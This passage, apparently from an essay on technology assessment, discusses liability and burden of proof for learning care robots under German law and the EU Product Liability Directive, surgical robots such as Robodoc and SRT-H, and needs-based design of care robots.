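The maker could not foresee this accident, but it knew the trolley would change in ways it had not tested, and it chose to sell the trolley without a fixed minimum braking distance. People can be held responsible for deciding to release something unpredictable. The argument against holding the maker responsible is strongest where the maker set sensible limits and the harm happened within them.

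Arranging compensation is easier than assigning blame. German law already makes the keeper of a car liable for injuries it causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A similar rule for learning robots would compensate the resident for her hip injury without her lawyer having to prove who was at fault, but it would leave Matthias's moral question open.

### The burden of proof

The group also recommended changing the burden of proof for damage. Under the European product liability directive of 1985, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. The nursing home resident would have had to prove a defect in a machine whose software and data she had never seen.

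Lawyers and technology assessors went on debating liability for years. Decker and colleagues asked in 2011 whether service robots should come under liability as strict as that for genetic engineering or nuclear power. They warned that very strict rules could keep robots off the market and that lax ones could make the public distrust them. In 2012 Hilgendorf gave the example of a self-driving wheelchair, whose user is more of a passenger than a driver. In 2023, according to acatech, it was still unclear whether the driver or the manufacturer was responsible when an AI-driven car had an accident. In Germany that uncertainty mainly affects the driver, the manufacturer and their insurers, since the victim can claim against the car's keeper in any case.

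The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether it is defective. If the resident presents a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and she can show that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

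This eases the burden of proof without fully reversing it. It also makes a black box more useful, because a court can order the maker to hand over the record. However, the maker can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded this defence. The defence could restore part of the responsibility gap for a robot that learnt its dangerous behaviour after sale.

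The directive covers claims against makers. A separate 2022 proposal would have made it easier to prove fault against others too, including users of AI systems, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. A claim that the nursing home had used its trolley carelessly therefore still depends mainly on national law.

### Surgical robots

The group recommended supporting surgical robots and did not expect autonomous surgery soon. Some German hospitals were already using Robodoc, a robot that worked by itself within narrow limits. It milled the cavity for an artificial hip into the thigh bone, following a plan based on a CT scan. Several patients later sued over injuries. In 2006 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that doctors who use a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks. The patient in that case still lost, because her doctors had warned her of the nerve damage she suffered.

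Surgical robots have since become a large business. Medical robots, most of them for surgery, brought in 47 per cent of service-robot revenue in 2019, according to Decker. The best-known system, da Vinci, is remote-controlled, so the surgeon still makes the movements.

Experiments have gone further. In 2022 STAR, a robot from Johns Hopkins University, sewed together sections of bowel in four live pigs under a surgeon's supervision. In *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim and colleagues, also mainly at Johns Hopkins, tested a learning system on part of a gallbladder removal. They trained it on recordings of people performing the steps. One neural network processes the camera images and gives the next instruction in ordinary language, and a second turns the instruction into movements. If a grip fails, the first network can give a correction. Without human help, the robot completed the 17 tasks needed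 to clip and cut the duct and artery on all eight gallbladders tested, which had been taken from pigs. It was slower than a surgeon.

Eight successes are impressive, but they are too few to show how often rare failures would occur. A robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still succeed in all eight about one time in seventeen. The organs also came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The group's forecast of "not soon" held for two decades, but it offers little guidance now that robots can carry out whole stages of an operation. The second recommendation has held up better. A surgeon can read the instructions that pass between the two networks and intervene, which partly meets the demand for transparency, although the network that moves the instruments remains opaque.

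### From robots to needs

Decker and his colleagues in Karlsruhe have made the clearest use of the 2001 study. Decker returned to the veto in a 2008 article on care robots, and his slides from 2017 and 2022 reproduce the recommendation on control word for word. The study by Krings and colleagues was part of a project that the federal research ministry funded to find topics for future research, which seems to be the closest the recommendations have come to policy. No published review of the book has turned up, nor has any law or government programme that names it as a source.

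Those colleagues also came to doubt that an assessment should start with a robot. Krings and colleagues, including Decker, called this perspective "technology push" and wanted more research that starts from what people in care need.

The usual argument for care robots is that there will be more old people and too few carers. Krings and colleagues accept that demand for care will grow, but not that meeting it requires a technical solution. Germany had 2.25 million people in need of care in 2007, and the projections they cite for 2050 range from 3.3 to 4.4 million, depending on how healthy people remain in old age. The supply of carers can change too. The number of trainees in care rose from 13,869 to 23,684 in five years, and well over half of geriatric nurses were still in the profession, or had returned to it, 15 years after training. More flexible jobs, new forms of housing and help from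 neighbours could also change who looks after whom.

The slow spread of care robots gave the study's recommendations some support. Kehl (2018) notes in *Wege zu verantwortungsvoller Forschung und Entwicklung im Bereich der Pflegerobotik* that few care robots had reached everyday use, although engineers had worked on them since the 1980s. About 50 German nursing homes had Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch. Care-O-bot, designed as a household assistant, was used without its arms to guide customers around electronics shops. Technical difficulty cannot fully explain the slow uptake, because Paro is about as complex as a robot vacuum cleaner, and those sell in the millions. Kehl thinks robot vacuum cleaners offer a benefit that care robots have not yet provided.

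In the method he describes, researchers first study life in a care setting without committing to any device. They then design possible solutions with the users and check at each stage, from the first idea to the pilot, whether the product still meets the need. One of the first projects to try this, WiMi-Care (2008–2011), tested Care-O-bot in a nursing home as a mobile butler and as an entertainment platform. But the project aimed to find suitable uses for service robots, so part of the solution was already decided. Decker's later dementia project came closer to this method because researchers observed a care home before experts proposed any technology.

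Kehl himself argues that starting from needs does not remove the ethical question. The existence of a need does not settle what society ought to provide, just as, for Gethmann, people's acceptance of a technology did not settle whether it was acceptable. For example, a daughter may have a real need to know that her father is safe, but he may still be right to refuse a robot that would watch him all night.
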